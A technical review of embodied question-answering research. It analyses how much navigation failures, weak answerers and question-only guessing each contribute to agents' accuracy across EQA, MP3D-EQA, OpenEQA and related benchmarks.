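PACMAN's answerer was also trained only on expert routes, so it learned to answer from close views of the target and had no practice with worse ones. In their original paper, Das and colleagues acknowledged that the navigator and answerer performed well on their own but were "poorly suited to work well with each other". Once the navigator left the shortest path, the answerer could receive unhelpful views of the target.

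Das and colleagues froze the answerer and tuned only the navigator. They could have addressed the problem by training the answerer on the navigator's own frames, but they did not want to force it to produce correct answers from "noisy or absent views". If the question is about the color of a car that is not in any of the frames, the answerer can only learn to predict "orange" more often by learning which colors cars usually have. Enough training of that kind would teach it to ignore the images.

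Because the answerer is frozen, it never learns to handle bad views. PACMAN's answerer must choose one of 172 answers and has no option for a missing target. Its weights for the five frames always sum to one, so five pictures of an empty hallway get as much total weight as five pictures of the car. A mostly beige hallway could push the answer toward "beige".

Systems with more modules have more places where such a mismatch can occur. Das and colleagues first trained NMC's subgoal-choosing network as if the networks that carry out its subgoals worked perfectly. They note that, after cloning, these networks had never had to coordinate or recover from their own navigation errors.

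### How much perfect navigation could add

A simple identity separates the contribution of navigation from that of answering. Let p be the chance that the navigator supplies a useful view, a the accuracy of the answers when it does, and g the accuracy when it doesn't. Then

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·g

This is true by definition once one has settled what counts as a useful view. With perfect navigation, p is 1 and the accuracy is simply a. The most that perfect navigation can add is therefore

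a − [p·a + (1 − p)·g] = (1 − p)(a − g)

Wu and colleagues' diagnosis that navigation is to blame for wrong answers holds only if agents rarely get a useful view of the object and the answerer does much better with one than without. Suppose a hypothetical agent gets a useful view in 20% of episodes, answers 60% of questions correctly with one, and answers 40% correctly without. Its accuracy is 44%, and perfect navigation would add 16 points. If it answered only 45% correctly with a useful view, its accuracy would be 41%, and perfect navigation would add just 4 points, even though its navigation is equally bad in both cases and its overall accuracy differs by only 3 points.

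The identity supports Wu and colleagues' claim that skill at answering hardly matters when the agent rarely sees the object. If the agent sees the object 20% of the time (p), raising its accuracy when it sees the object (a) by 10 points adds only 2 points to the overall score. Raising its accuracy when it has to guess (g) by 10 points adds 8, so an agent can climb the rankings by guessing better.

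The calculation assumes that a stays the same as navigation improves, which may not be true. The episodes in which a weak navigator already finds the object are probably the easier ones, with a large sofa in the next room rather than a kettle at the far end of the house. Measuring a on those episodes would then overstate the possible gain. Giving the answerer frames from correct routes for every question avoids this bias, although those frames may not show the target from the best angle.

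g can be lower than the score of a question-only baseline, even though neither model has seen the object. A question-only model always gives the most common answer to each question. An answerer trained on expert routes has learned to rely on its images, and off-route frames give it false evidence. Even on correct routes, visual input doesn't always help. Wijmans and colleagues tested one answerer that used colored 3D points instead of camera images. It scored 36.1% on the validation questions, compared with 38.3% for the best question-only model, though the difference is only about three questions. Their answerers with camera images scored between 38.4% and 46.2%.

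Let q be the question-only score. If g is below q and a is above it, the whole agent does worse than a model with no camera whenever

p < (q − g)/(a − g)

For example, if a is 60%, q is 45% and g is 35%, the agent needs a useful view in at least 40% of episodes to match the blind model. Better navigation would close this gap, and so would an answerer that detected when the target was missing and gave the most common answer instead. The fallback answer would add (1 − p)(q − g) to the score without improving navigation.

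### One reward for a hundred actions

Reinforcement learning lets the navigator make mistakes and recover from them, but the feedback is hard to learn from. Das and colleagues give the example "How many rooms contain chairs?" The agent must visit the rooms, recognize the chairs, count each room once, and stop when no rooms are left. That may take hundreds of actions, and the only feedback is whether the final number was right. After a wrong answer, this feedback doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood the question, failed to recognize a chair, missed a room or miscounted. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Rewards this rare are called sparse, and most random sequences of actions never earn one.

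EQA v1 leaves out counting questions, but the problem remains in a milder form. Das and colleagues trained the navigator with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes an episode's actions more likely if the reward was above a running average and less likely if it was below. A correct guess from the wrong room therefore reinforces the route that led there, while a perfect route to the fireplace becomes less likely if the answerer then mistakes brown for black.

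PACMAN earns 5 points for stopping and answering correctly, so by the identity, a useful view adds 5(a − g) points on average. If a is 50% and g is 40%, that is only half a point, while the reward in any single episode is either 0 or 5. It takes about 200 episodes of each kind of route to tell them apart with reasonable confidence, meaning that the difference in average reward is twice its standard error. If a is 90% and g is 10%, a few episodes of each are enough. A weak answerer can therefore keep the navigator from learning, and some apparent navigation failures in the test house may have started as answering failures during training.

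The small reward for approaching the target gives the navigator more frequent feedback. However, the entire walk from T-50 in the enlarged dataset earns less than 0.05 points, and this reward is the same whether the agent ends up facing the fireplace or the wall next to it.

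## Tests that replace the navigator with a perfect one

If bad navigation causes most wrong answers, an answerer that receives images from a correct route should get most answers right. Researchers can check this by having the simulator follow the correct route and pass the images to the answerer, while keeping the questions the same. This condition is called oracle navigation, and the difference between its score and the whole agent's score estimates how much navigation errors lower the agent's score. In the accounting identity, the test sets the chance of a useful view, p, to 1.

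### First results in simulated and scanned homes

Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*, trained PACMAN's answerer on the last five frames of expert routes in the enlarged EQA v1. When also tested on frames from correct routes, it answered 55.9% of questions correctly. A version that averaged the question's word vectors, ignoring their order, scored 56.5%. The whole PACMAN agent, after reinforcement learning, had scored 50.2% from T-10 and 40.8% from T-50. Perfect routes therefore raised accuracy by about 6 points when the agent started near the object and 15 when it started far away, but 44% of answers were still wrong.

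Not all of those 15 points came from seeing the object. Under the accounting identity, the whole agent's 40.8% is a weighted average of a, its accuracy with a useful view, and g, its accuracy without one. If a is 55.9%, then g can be at most 40.8%. Yet a method that only looked up each question in the training set and gave the most common answer there scored 48.5%. PACMAN's images must therefore have misled it when it had no useful view. An answerer that used the lookup whenever it had no useful view would have recovered at least half of the 15 points without any better navigation. This split is approximate because the scores come from separate training runs.

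Thomason and colleagues ran nearly the same test, using the same design of answerer and the last five frames of the correct route. Their model answered 64.0% of the questions correctly, against 48.8% for a model given only the question. That is 8 points higher than Anand and colleagues' result from a very similar test, which suggests that gaps of a few points don't mean much. Even at the higher score, the model got more than a third of the questions wrong.

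A further test on the IQA questions about simulated kitchens gave the answerer a top-down map with the true position of every object, which removes errors of recognition as well as navigation. Accuracy was 88.3% in new kitchens and 89.3% in familiar ones, compared with 41.7% for always giving the most common answer. So the reasoning step worked almost as well in new kitchens as in familiar ones, at least for simple questions about whether objects are present, how many there are and what contains them. The trouble with unfamiliar kitchens must arise earlier, when the agent searches for objects or tries to recognize them.

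Results were less encouraging in the scanned homes of MP3D-EQA. On correct routes, the best answerer that Wijmans and colleagues trained got 46.2% of the 130 validation questions right. That was 8 points, or about ten questions, more than the best question-only model. An answerer of PACMAN's type, using camera images from the same routes, scored 40.0%, less than 2 points above the question-only model. The choice of answerer made a difference of about 6 points, so it mattered almost as much as having images.

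Wijmans and colleagues also found that better navigation did not reliably produce better answers. When they gave more weight to changes of action in training, their navigators finished closer to the target and got a better view of it, but answer accuracy did not improve. Adding camera images or 3D points to the navigator's input improved the final view more than it improved the answers. They suspect that their answerers were too simple to benefit.

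### When the shortest route gives a poor view

A correct route need not provide the best images for answering the question. In the original EQA experiments, Das and colleagues fed their answerer the shortest routes and got a mean rank of 3.21 for the correct answer, where lower is better. Five of their six agents did better than this from T-10, three from T-30 and none from T-50, and the best agent score was 2.99. These agents had navigated for themselves, often badly, and the answerer had trained on shortest routes, so it should have done better with those.

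Das and colleagues attribute this to the shortest route, which takes the agent to the object but may not give it the best view. The close-up at the end helps with a question about the color of a sofa, but much less with a question about which room the sofa is in, because the rest of the room is out of view. An agent that stops two meters short could have a more useful view. The differences in mean rank are small, though, and mean rank can improve without the agent answering any more questions correctly.

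To avoid poor views, Wijmans and colleagues ended every correct route at the viewpoint that scored best on their overlap measure, which favors a clear view of the object with some of its surroundings. A poor view is therefore unlikely to explain why their best answerer got 54% of the questions wrong. Other possible reasons are that the answerers had only 767 training questions and that a color question could require choosing between shades as close as off-white and white.

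### Longer videos and harder questions

In *VideoNavQA*, Cangea, Belilovsky and colleagues (2019) removed navigation from the task. They chose two points in different rooms of a House3D house, computed the shortest route between them, and recorded what an agent would see along the way. A program then listed the objects and rooms visible in the video and generated a question that could be answered from them. The dataset has about 101,000 pairs of videos and questions. It uses 622 houses for training, 65 for validation and 56 for testing, and no house appears in more than one set.

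The questions are harder than those in EQA v1. Their 28 types include counting objects, comparing the sizes of two rooms, and checking whether two objects have the same color. The evidence may also appear anywhere in the video, which can be 140 frames long, rather than only in the last five frames. To keep training manageable, Cangea and colleagues used one random frame from every four.

| Model | All questions | Yes or no | Numbers | Other answers |
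|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only (LSTM) | 56.5% | 68.4% | 38.9% | 35.3% |
| Best overall, question and video | 64.5% | 73.5% | 49.6% | 49.2% |

A model that saw only the video always gave the most common answer and scored about 33%. Adding the right video to the question raised accuracy by 8 points over the question alone. The gain was only 5 points on yes-or-no questions, which make up about two thirds of the dataset, and 14 points on questions about colors, rooms and object types. All six network designs that used both video and question scored between 62.3% and 64.5%, so the way they combined the two made little difference.

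VideoNavQA cannot measure how much navigation errors reduce accuracy, because no navigating agent attempted these questions. It does show that networks of that period could not have done well on such questions even with nearly ideal routes. Cangea and colleagues proposed solving this video version first and adding navigation later.

### An agent that answered without arriving

The small networks of 2018 and 2019 had to learn about rooms and furniture from a few hundred houses. In *Answering Without Arriving*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a vision-language model (VLM), which has general knowledge from pretraining on large amounts of images and text. They used Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, in every condition of the main comparison.

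The test set has 200 episodes in 53 computer-generated houses, with four multiple-choice questions per episode. In each episode, the simulator has a correct route from the starting point to a target object, such as a particular painting. The agent is told to find an object of that type, and afterwards it has to answer questions about other things along the correct route, such as whether a sink came into view before or after a houseplant. A person who had walked the route could answer most of them from memory.

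When the model navigated for itself, it received the current image and the target's type, and chose one of six actions: move ahead, turn left, turn right, look up, look down, or declare that it was done. It then answered the questions using up to six images spaced evenly along its own route. In the replay condition, the simulator followed the correct route, and the model received the frames that the question generator had stored as evidence for each question.

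The model did not reach the target in any episode when it acted for itself. It always chose a valid action, but it traveled only 1.03 meters on average. Even so, it answered 45.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.0% for random guessing. It scored 45.4% with no images and 39.0% when it saw only the answer choices. On the replayed routes it scored 57.4%, 11.9 points more than when it acted for itself.

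One episode from a pilot run shows that an agent can answer without navigating. The agent took eight actions without changing position, while the replay covered 10.75 meters and reached the target. One question was whether a toilet had been visible in the kitchen. Both conditions produced the correct answer, "No", which anyone could guess from knowing what kitchens contain.

If poor navigation caused the gap, we might expect a larger gap on longer routes. Garg and colleagues divided the episodes into four groups of 50.

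| Average length of replayed route | Acting for itself | Replayed route | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 m | 49.5% | 61.5% | 12.0 points |
| 11.3 m | 44.5% | 52.5% | 8.0 points |
| 16.1 m | 50.0% | 60.0% | 10.0 points |
| 22.9 m | 38.0% | 55.5% | 17.5 points |

The gap is largest on the longest routes but doesn't rise steadily with distance. Each group has only 200 questions, so the standard error of each gap is up to about 5 points, and the groups contain different mixes of questions. An agent that moves only about a meter is at nearly the same disadvantage on a 7-meter route as on a 23-meter one, so this experiment was very unlikely to reveal a strong effect of distance.

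### How far the 12-point gap can be trusted

Part of the navigation failure came from how Garg and colleagues set up the agent. It had no memory of its previous images or actions, and the model always picked its most probable output, so the same image always led to the same action. If the agent turned left when facing a wall, and the next view made it turn right, it would face the wall again and repeat the cycle until something stopped it.

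A rule ended 172 of the 200 episodes because the agent had taken eight steps in a row without changing position. Turning and looking up or down counted toward the eight, even though they can reveal new parts of a room. At 30 degrees per turn, one of the simulator's settings, a full look around takes twelve steps, so the rule would end the episode before the agent had finished. Half of all episodes lasted nine actions or fewer, although the limit was three times the number of actions in the correct route.

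Garg and colleagues also ran MomaGraph-R1, a VLM trained to describe a scene as a graph of objects and their relations. It reached no targets either and traveled 0.46 meters on average. But the same stopping rule applied, and its scene summary covered only the current step, so its failure adds little evidence about what a better-equipped agent could do. *SuperNav-1.5* (2026) gives a reason to expect more from such an agent, because adding a structured spatial memory and related navigation tools to the same reasoning model helped it collect and retain evidence on 150 EQA tasks.

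The scores for each type of question reveal further problems.

| Example question | Questions | No images | Acting for itself | Replayed route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In how many rooms did the robot see a painting? | 131 | 61.1% | 61.1% | 69.5% |
| How many electronic objects did it see in the whole house? | 120 | 33.3% | 27.5% | 30.5% |
| How many rooms did it enter? | 116 | 28.4% | 32.8% | 68.1% |
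| Which of these objects did it see in the bathroom? | 113 | 57.5% | 40.7% | 71.4% |
| Was a statue visible and later gone from view? | 102 | 36.3% | 61.8% | 39.6% |
| In which room did it see a bed? | 80 | 65.0% | 46.3% | 65.4% |
| Did it see a sink before or after a houseplant? | 73 | 43.8% | 57.5% | 73.2% |
| How many chairs did it see in the kitchen? | 65 | 36.9% | 38.5% | 46.2% |

The largest gain from replay, 35 points, came on questions about how many rooms were entered. Garg and colleagues found that replay supplied one to four images per question, and that the number of images equaled the correct number of rooms in 69 of the 116 questions. A program that only counted the images would therefore score 59.5%. The model scored 68.1%, but it may have used both the count and the content of the images, so the 9-point difference does not measure how much vision helped.

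These questions account for more than 40% of the overall gain from replay. Without them, the gap between replaying the route and acting alone shrinks from 12 points to about 8.

Another flaw has the opposite effect. For questions about whether an object later disappeared from view, the replay supplied the first and last frames in which the object was visible, but no later frame in which it was missing. The model could not see the disappearance and scored only 39.6%, while the agent that never moved scored 61.8%. Without these questions and those about the number of rooms, the gap is 13 to 14 points, close to the headline figure of 12, because the two flaws roughly cancel.

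The near-tie between acting alone and having no images is more of a coincidence, because gains on some questions happened to balance losses on others. With its own images, the agent scored 17 points lower on which objects were in a room and 19 points lower on which room an object was in, but 26 points higher on disappearances and 14 points higher on the order of sightings. The comparison is also uneven because the prompt without images named the room containing the target, while the agent's answering prompt did not. The near-tie is therefore poor evidence that the model ignored its images.

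The replay also picked out the relevant frames for each question, so it did more than replace the navigator. An agent that walked the correct route would still have to find those frames among the 42 that an average route contains. Garg and colleagues did not test a perfect walk with evenly spaced images, which would have separated the benefit of the route from the benefit of choosing the frames. Their scoring could also penalize a competent agent that took another route to the target, since the answers depend on what was visible along one particular route.

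### Better answerers and larger gaps

Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Do Embodied VLMs Actually Use Their Scene-Graph Memory?*, tried several other models on the same 800 questions, and some scored above 57.4%. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an older model with eight times as many parameters, scored 61.1% with the stored evidence frames and no training on the benchmark. After training on the benchmark's 5,000 training episodes, MomaGraph-R1 scored 64.8% with no images or other record of the route, apparently because it had learned which answers were likely. A low score on replayed routes therefore partly reflects unfamiliarity with the questions.

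The trained model scored 83.4% when it was given a text description of the route, produced from the simulator's records. The descriptions listed the rooms in order and the main objects in each, with the times they were visible. This removes most of the difficulty of recognizing objects, some of which covered as few as 33 pixels of the original images. The rise from 64.8% to 83.4% shows that the smaller model failed to extract a good deal of the route's usable information from pictures.

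OpenEQA's recorded tours provide another test without navigation, using scans of real places. Each tour shows the model around, but its route wasn't chosen for the question. According to the baseline scores listed in *R4* (2025), a paper on memory for VLMs, people scored 86.8% in this setting. GPT-4V, a leading model when OpenEQA appeared in 2024, scored 55.3%, and GPT-4 without images scored 33.5%. Adding images raised the score by about 22 points, but GPT-4V was still more than 31 points behind people even though it didn't have to navigate.

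A stronger model can make navigation look like a larger part of the problem. In *CityEQA*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved the task outdoors, to a drone in a simulated city. They gave GPT-4o 200 questions, each with an image from the spot where a person had written the question. It scored 4.37 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 84% using OpenEQA's conversion. Their own agent, which also used GPT-4o but had to find the view itself, scored 3.00, or 50%. GPT-4 with no image scored 1.90, or 23%.

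Having the right view added 34 points here, more than twice the largest gain in the EQA v1 tests. Distance alone doesn't explain the gain, because the agent finished an average of 47 meters from the target, not much farther than the 39 meters for people who controlled the drone, yet those people scored 4.94. The vantage-point problem appears again here on a smaller scale. Zhao and colleagues found that the agent did better when it could adjust its final view with small movements, up to about nine steps. People also scored slightly higher when they could move than when they received the prepared image, 4.94 against 4.87, because moving let them look around obstructions and reflections.

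This pattern follows from the identity, because the accuracy lost to bad navigation, (1 − p)(a − g), grows as the answerer gets better at using a good view. The city results come from a single outdoor scene, so they do not show how large the effect is in unfamiliar buildings. Images from correct routes raised accuracy in nearly all the indoor tests that supplied them, but between 36% and 54% of answers were still wrong. Wu and colleagues were right that bad navigation lowered those agents' scores, but fixing navigation alone would not have made the agents reliable.

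## Tests that remove vision or the question, and scoring that requires evidence

Oracle navigation gives the answerer better images than the agent could find by itself. Researchers can also take an input away. If an agent scores about as well without its camera, the camera contributed little to its score. Similarly, if a navigator moves just as well without the question, it wasn't using the question to guide its search.

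### Answering without a camera

In *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*, Anand and colleagues trained several models that received only the question. The best one turned each word into a vector of 100 numbers, averaged the vectors and passed the result to a linear classifier. It answered 50.3% of the EQA v1 test questions correctly. Of the navigating agents that had appeared by then, only NMC scored higher, and only when it started 10 actions from the target, where it reached 53.6%.

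This was possible because all but 6 of the 933 test questions also occur in the training set, so a model can learn the usual answer to each even though the test houses are new. The answers are also skewed, with brown, grey and black making up 59% of all answers in the dataset. Always giving the most common answer scores only 17.2%, so the blind model must have learned which answer goes with which question. Thomason and colleagues found that each question tends to have one answer that is as common as all its other answers combined. For example, half of the bathtubs are grey.

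Das and colleagues had tried to prevent this by dropping questions with a normalized entropy below 0.5, but that cutoff is lenient. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of which is correct in 88% of houses. Its normalized entropy is 0.53, so it stays in the dataset, and a model without visual input will be right in 88% of houses by always giving the more common answer.

The blind model scored 53.3% on questions about color and 51.7% on those about rooms, but 9.1% on those about what is on, above, below or next to an object. This last type has more varied answers and makes up 2.4% of the training set. It may be the best test of vision in EQA v1, but it has too few questions to affect the overall score much.

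### When images make the answers worse

Anand and colleagues concluded that seeing the house made the agents' answers worse. Their best blind model is a poor basis for that claim, because it may just have processed the text better than PACMAN did. A fairer comparison uses PACMAN's own question encoder, which they also trained without images.

| What PACMAN's answerer received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
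| Question only | 46.1% |
| Question and the agent's own frames, from T-50 | 40.8% |
| Question and the agent's own frames, from T-30 | 42.3% |
| Question and the agent's own frames, from T-10 | 50.2% |
| Question and frames from correct routes | 55.9% |

About 4 of the 10 points by which the best blind model beats PACMAN at T-50 come from better use of the text. The other 5 points are a little over twice their standard error, which is fair evidence that the images hurt, while the 4-point deficit at T-30 could be chance. The agent scores also come from a separate paper with a slightly different number of test questions. Frames from near the object helped, and frames from correct routes helped by almost 10 points, so the images hurt only agents that started far away.

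Images can help even without the question. When Thomason and colleagues gave an answerer only the last frames of the correct route, it scored 44.2%, not far below the 48.8% for the question alone. The route ends at the object, so the model can guess the color that fills the picture. This works only because the simulator has already chosen where to stop. On the IQA questions about kitchens, a program placed the objects at random. There, neither the question alone (41.7%) nor the map of objects alone (43.5%) did much better than chance, although the two together worked well.

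Ilinykh, Emampoor and Dobnik (2022) tested misleading images more directly in *Look and Answer the Question*. They trained PACMAN's answerer on the scanned homes of MP3D-EQA, then replaced its images with black ones, random noise or frames showing a different house or room.

| Images in training | Images in testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 38.0% |
| None | None | 36.2% |
| Black | Black | 32.3% |
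| Normal | From another house or room | 26.6% |
| Normal | Black | 24.6% |
| Normal | Random noise | 21.1% |

The right images raised the question-only score by less than 2 points, but the wrong images lowered it by almost 10, so the answerer clearly depended on its images. Ilinykh and colleagues also computed Cohen's kappa, which measures how much more often a model is right than expected from how common each answer is. It was close to zero in every condition. They suggest that the model had picked up broad visual patterns but couldn't make out the details of a particular scene.

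These scores can be substituted into the accounting identity for answer accuracy. The accuracy with a useful view, a, is 38.0%. The question-only score, q, is 36.2%. Frames from the wrong place put g, the accuracy without a useful view, at roughly 26.6%. An agent with this answerer would need a useful view in (q − g)/(a − g), or 84%, of episodes to match a model with no camera. If a were 45%, about what the best answerer of Wijmans and colleagues scored on correct routes, the agent would still need a useful view in 52% of episodes. Frames from elsewhere in the right house may mislead less than frames from another house, so both the 84% and the 52% could be too high.

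Poor visual features seem to be part of the problem. In *There's a Microwave in the Hallway*, a thesis on the same answerer, Emampoor (2022) found that adding object features from a detector trained on a large image collection helped. Emampoor also notes that MP3D-EQA contains few objects with unusual colors. A model that has seen mostly white and silver refrigerators can learn to guess those colors without using the image.

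### Newer questions, newer guesses

Large language models can guess well even without a skewed training set because they already know a lot about homes. On OpenEQA's recorded tours, GPT-4 scored 33.5% from the question alone. Some of the questions have a likely answer, such as "no" when asked whether the microwave door is propped open. With images, GPT-4V scored 22 points higher, or 16 points higher if we use the 49.6% that Majumdar and colleagues report for it. They also found that models with images were often no better than models without them on questions about spatial relations.

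In the active setting, where the agent has to explore, blind GPT-4 scored 35.5% and GPT-4V scored 41.8%. *Grounded, or a Good Guesser?* (Shelton, Wingerd and colleagues, 2025) reports these two scores but swaps them. Images added only about 6 points when GPT-4V had to find the views itself. The two settings don't use the same set of questions, and the GPT-4V score has a margin of about 3 points, but the contrast is what one would expect if navigation were holding the model back.

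Shelton and colleagues built a benchmark in which every question appears twice, in two environments with different correct answers, and the model chooses between those two answers. A model that sees only the text can't tell the two cases apart, so it can't expect to get more than half of them right. The dataset has 424 such cases in the video game Minecraft. GPT-4o scored 50.7% without images and 82.7% with screenshots from people who had explored the environments to find the answers. Those people took 279 actions on average, and only three of their recordings required no action. The test doesn't require an agent to navigate, and Minecraft looks nothing like a scanned home, but the 32-point gain from images is easy to interpret.

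Other recent benchmarks also prevent most guessing without images. In *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), which asks about events in long first-person videos, a text-only model scored 23.8% on four-way multiple choice, slightly below chance. *Lost on Campus* (2026) found that a text-only version of Qwen3.5-27B did about as well as chance on its questions, and that images helped substantially. The same model navigated badly. It got within 2.5 meters of the goal in only 9.9% of 1,500 cases, and in 18.1% of those that started 5 to 10 meters away. Guessing still works in some tests, though, and the blind model of Garg and colleagues beat random guessing by 12 points.

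### Moving without a camera or a question

Wu and colleagues argued for a different remedy for blind guessing, which was to report navigation alongside accuracy, because a blind model may answer well but makes no progress toward the object. In their table, the blind model's distance progress is −0.02, −0.13 and −0.44 meters from T-10, T-30 and T-50, compared with 0.23, 1.48 and 2.36 meters for their own LSTM agent. The blind model has no navigator, so its figures presumably describe random movement.

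This exposes a model that only reads the question. But a navigator can also make progress without looking, as Wijmans and colleagues found in scanned homes. Their simplest navigator always moved forward. The table compares it with some of their trained networks, all using the same answerer. View quality runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible view of the object from any position.

| Navigator | Progress from T-30 | Progress from T-50 | View quality from T-30 | Accuracy from T-30 |
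|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forward | 0.57 m | 1.39 m | 0.05 | 37.9% |
| Random moves | 0.63 m | 0.89 m | 0.07 | 36.8% |
| Memory, no camera | 1.07 m | 1.71 m | 0.09 | 37.5% |
| Memory and camera | 0.74 m | 1.37 m | 0.14 | 40.3% |
| Memory, camera and question | 0.73 m | 1.35 m | 0.14 | 39.4% |
| Memory, camera and 3D points | 0.96 m | 1.76 m | 0.18 | 39.3% |
| Correct route | 1.89 m | 3.54 m | 0.58 | 45.1% |

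From T-50, the navigator that always moved forward covered 39% of the distance, slightly more than a trained network with a memory, a camera and the question. This is because the simulator has just walked the agent along the correct route, so the agent is usually facing the right way. The navigator also rarely overshoots by much, because it hits a wall or a piece of furniture and keeps pushing against it until it runs out of actions. From T-30, two thirds of its actions were collisions.

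Random movement benefits from the same head start because the agent drifts forward on average. It has no backward action, and its left and right turns tend to cancel out.

The blind network with memory, which could count its steps and stop, did better still. From T-30 it made more progress than any network with a camera, and from T-50 the best camera network beat it by only 4 centimeters. Starting agents in a random direction would remove much of this advantage. The same advantage probably inflates distance progress on EQA v1 somewhat, because Das and colleagues placed their agents in the same way, so even the modest progress of PACMAN and NMC may overstate how well they could navigate.

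Thomason and colleagues tested the EQA v1 navigator by replacing its images, its question or both with zeros. Removing the images made it stop roughly half a meter to a meter farther from the target, while removing the question didn't make it stop any farther away. From T-50, the navigator stopped 8.83 meters from the target with or without the question, 9.51 meters away without images, and 9.56 meters away without either. From T-30, it stopped 4.17 meters away with both inputs and 4.11 meters away without the question.

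The table from the scanned homes shows the same thing, even though most questions about those homes name the room to go to. Wijmans and colleagues found that adding the question changed the routes their camera-equipped navigators took in individual episodes but did not improve them on average. They blame behavior cloning, which gives a network no practice in exploring.

In the one-room THOR-Nav task, by contrast, removing the question cut the success rate of Thomason and colleagues' agent from 77.7% to 35.6% in familiar kitchens and from 18.1% to 7.5% in new ones. So a cloned navigator can learn to use a question when there are three possible targets in a single room. The early EQA navigators didn't learn to do this in whole houses. They were bad at finding the car, as Wu and colleagues had argued, but their movements also suggest that they weren't using the question to search for it.

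The same kind of test has been run on Room-to-Room, where agents follow written directions. Images raised the success rate of an agent trained by behavioral cloning from 23.0% to 27.1% in familiar homes but lowered it from 22.1% to 19.6% in new ones. The network had apparently learned visual cues that held only in the training homes. With student forcing, which lets the agent leave the expert route during training, images raised success in new homes from 13.9% to 21.8%. Images of unfamiliar homes can therefore help an agent, depending on how it was trained.

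### Checking what the agent saw

If a navigator can get close to the object without vision and an answerer can guess correctly without it, reporting both distance and accuracy doesn't show that any particular answer was based on what the agent saw. Wu and colleagues wrote that their agent's progress "lends credibility" to its answers, but the agent may have approached the object in some episodes and guessed correctly in others.

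View quality, the overlap between the object's outline and a box in the middle of the image, comes closer to what matters. Wijmans and colleagues made the box half as wide as the picture and 60% as high, and computed the overlap as follows:

IoU = (area inside both the outline and the box) / (area inside either one)

IoU stands for intersection over union. The value is highest when the object fills the box without spilling far outside it.

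This measure distinguishes navigators with similar distance scores. From T-30, the blind network with memory got closer to the object than the network with a camera and 3D points, but its view quality was half as high. The network with a camera and 3D points still scored only 0.18, compared with 0.58 for the correct route. This is some of the most direct evidence for the navigation diagnosis, because the agents ended with poor views even after covering half the distance. However, replacing those views with the ones from the correct route raised accuracy by only about 6 points, so the answerer was also weak.

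View quality says nothing about whether the answer used the view. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Destination*, tried to score the two together. Their dataset, EXPRESS-Bench, has 2,044 questions in scanned buildings. A vision-language model wrote each question from the image at the end of a route, and people then removed the unclear ones. To score an agent, another model gives each answer a mark σ from 1 to 5 for correctness and a second mark δ for evidence. δ is 1 if the agent's final image is relevant and the answer describes it accurately, 0.5 if the image is relevant but the description is wrong, and 0 if the image is irrelevant. The overall score is

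C = (1/N) Σ (σᵢ · δᵢ)/5 × 100%

One question is where the user left a bathrobe in the bathroom, and the answer is on a hook on the wall. An agent gets full marks if it gives this answer while looking at the hook, but zero if it does so while facing a hallway. Jiang and colleagues also report C*, which ignores the evidence by setting every δ to 1.

| Agent | C*, ignoring evidence | C, requiring evidence | Final distance |
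|---|---|---|---|
| Three language models without images | 57.3–59.2% | – | – |
| Random exploration | 62.8% | 37.0% | 7.26 m |
| Frontier exploration | 60.2% | 38.6% | 6.64 m |
| Random, then searching a relevant room | 63.3% | 38.5% | 6.46 m |
| Fine-EQA, the benchmark's own method | 64.0% | 40.6% | 6.43 m |
| People watching the correct route | 84.0% | – | – |

In frontier exploration, an agent repeatedly moves to the boundary between mapped free space and unmapped space. This method does worse than random exploration when only answers count, but better when the scoring also requires evidence. All four exploring agents score 21 to 26 points lower when evidence is required.

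C* inflates the blind scores because the lowest σ is 1, so a completely wrong answer still earns 20%. On OpenEQA's scale, where a wrong answer earns nothing, the best blind model would score about 49%, Fine-EQA 55% and people 80%. Fine-EQA, which explores the building, would therefore score about 6 points higher than the best blind model, a gain similar to the one in OpenEQA's active setting.

This may be because the agents finished, on average, about as far from the target as they had started. The average correct route is 6.6 meters long, and the agents stopped between 6.4 and 7.3 meters from its end. An agent doesn't have to stand exactly where the question's image was taken, but at that distance it will often be in the wrong room.

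C has its own weakness, because it counts only evidence in the agent's final image. An agent that saw the bathrobe, walked on and then answered correctly would lose its marks. The low scores therefore include both answers given without any evidence and answers whose evidence came earlier. Choosing the right image matters a lot on this benchmark. When Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a random tenth of the frames from the correct route, it scored 58.4% on C*, no better than the blind models. The questions are about the end of the route, and such a sample usually leaves out the last frame.

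### Declining to answer

An agent that hasn't found the evidence could also say so. PACMAN could not do this, and most later benchmarks give no credit for it. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people to write questions for a household robot and judged that 32.4% of the 500 questions lacked information needed to answer them. They then had annotators rewrite all 1,636 OpenEQA questions so that an agent should decline to answer, and paired these with the originals in a dataset called AbstainEQA.

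The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the agent declines to answer. The best of the six models compared was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025.

| Why the agent should decline | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would have to touch something | What is inside the box? | 60.9% | 98.7% |
| Several objects fit the description | What is on the white cabinet? | 4.4% | 88.6% |
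| The images don't contain the information | What is the area of the bedroom? | 86.3% | 99.1% |
| The question assumes something false | What is the missing teddy bear made of? | 39.7% | 94.2% |
| The answer is a matter of taste | Is the painting beautiful? | 15.1% | 75.2% |
| All questions | | 42.8% | 91.2% |

GPT-4o declined 32.1% of the questions, GPT-5 22.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1.0%. The low scores on ambiguous objects call for some caution, because the test treats the original OpenEQA questions as clear, but Jiang and colleagues judged 62.3% of them to be ambiguous. OpenEQA rewards a model for making a reasonable guess about which cabinet the user means.

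Unanswerable questions also disturbed navigation. Wu, Zhou and colleagues ran an exploring agent called 3D-Mem on 184 questions and on unanswerable versions of them with the same target objects. On the unanswerable versions, its success rate at reaching the target or a view of it fell from 77.2% to 61.4%, and it processed 51 frames per question instead of 36. In a sample of 100 successful episodes, the altered question made 44 routes longer and 40 shorter. The agent sometimes gave up early and sometimes kept searching when further search couldn't help.

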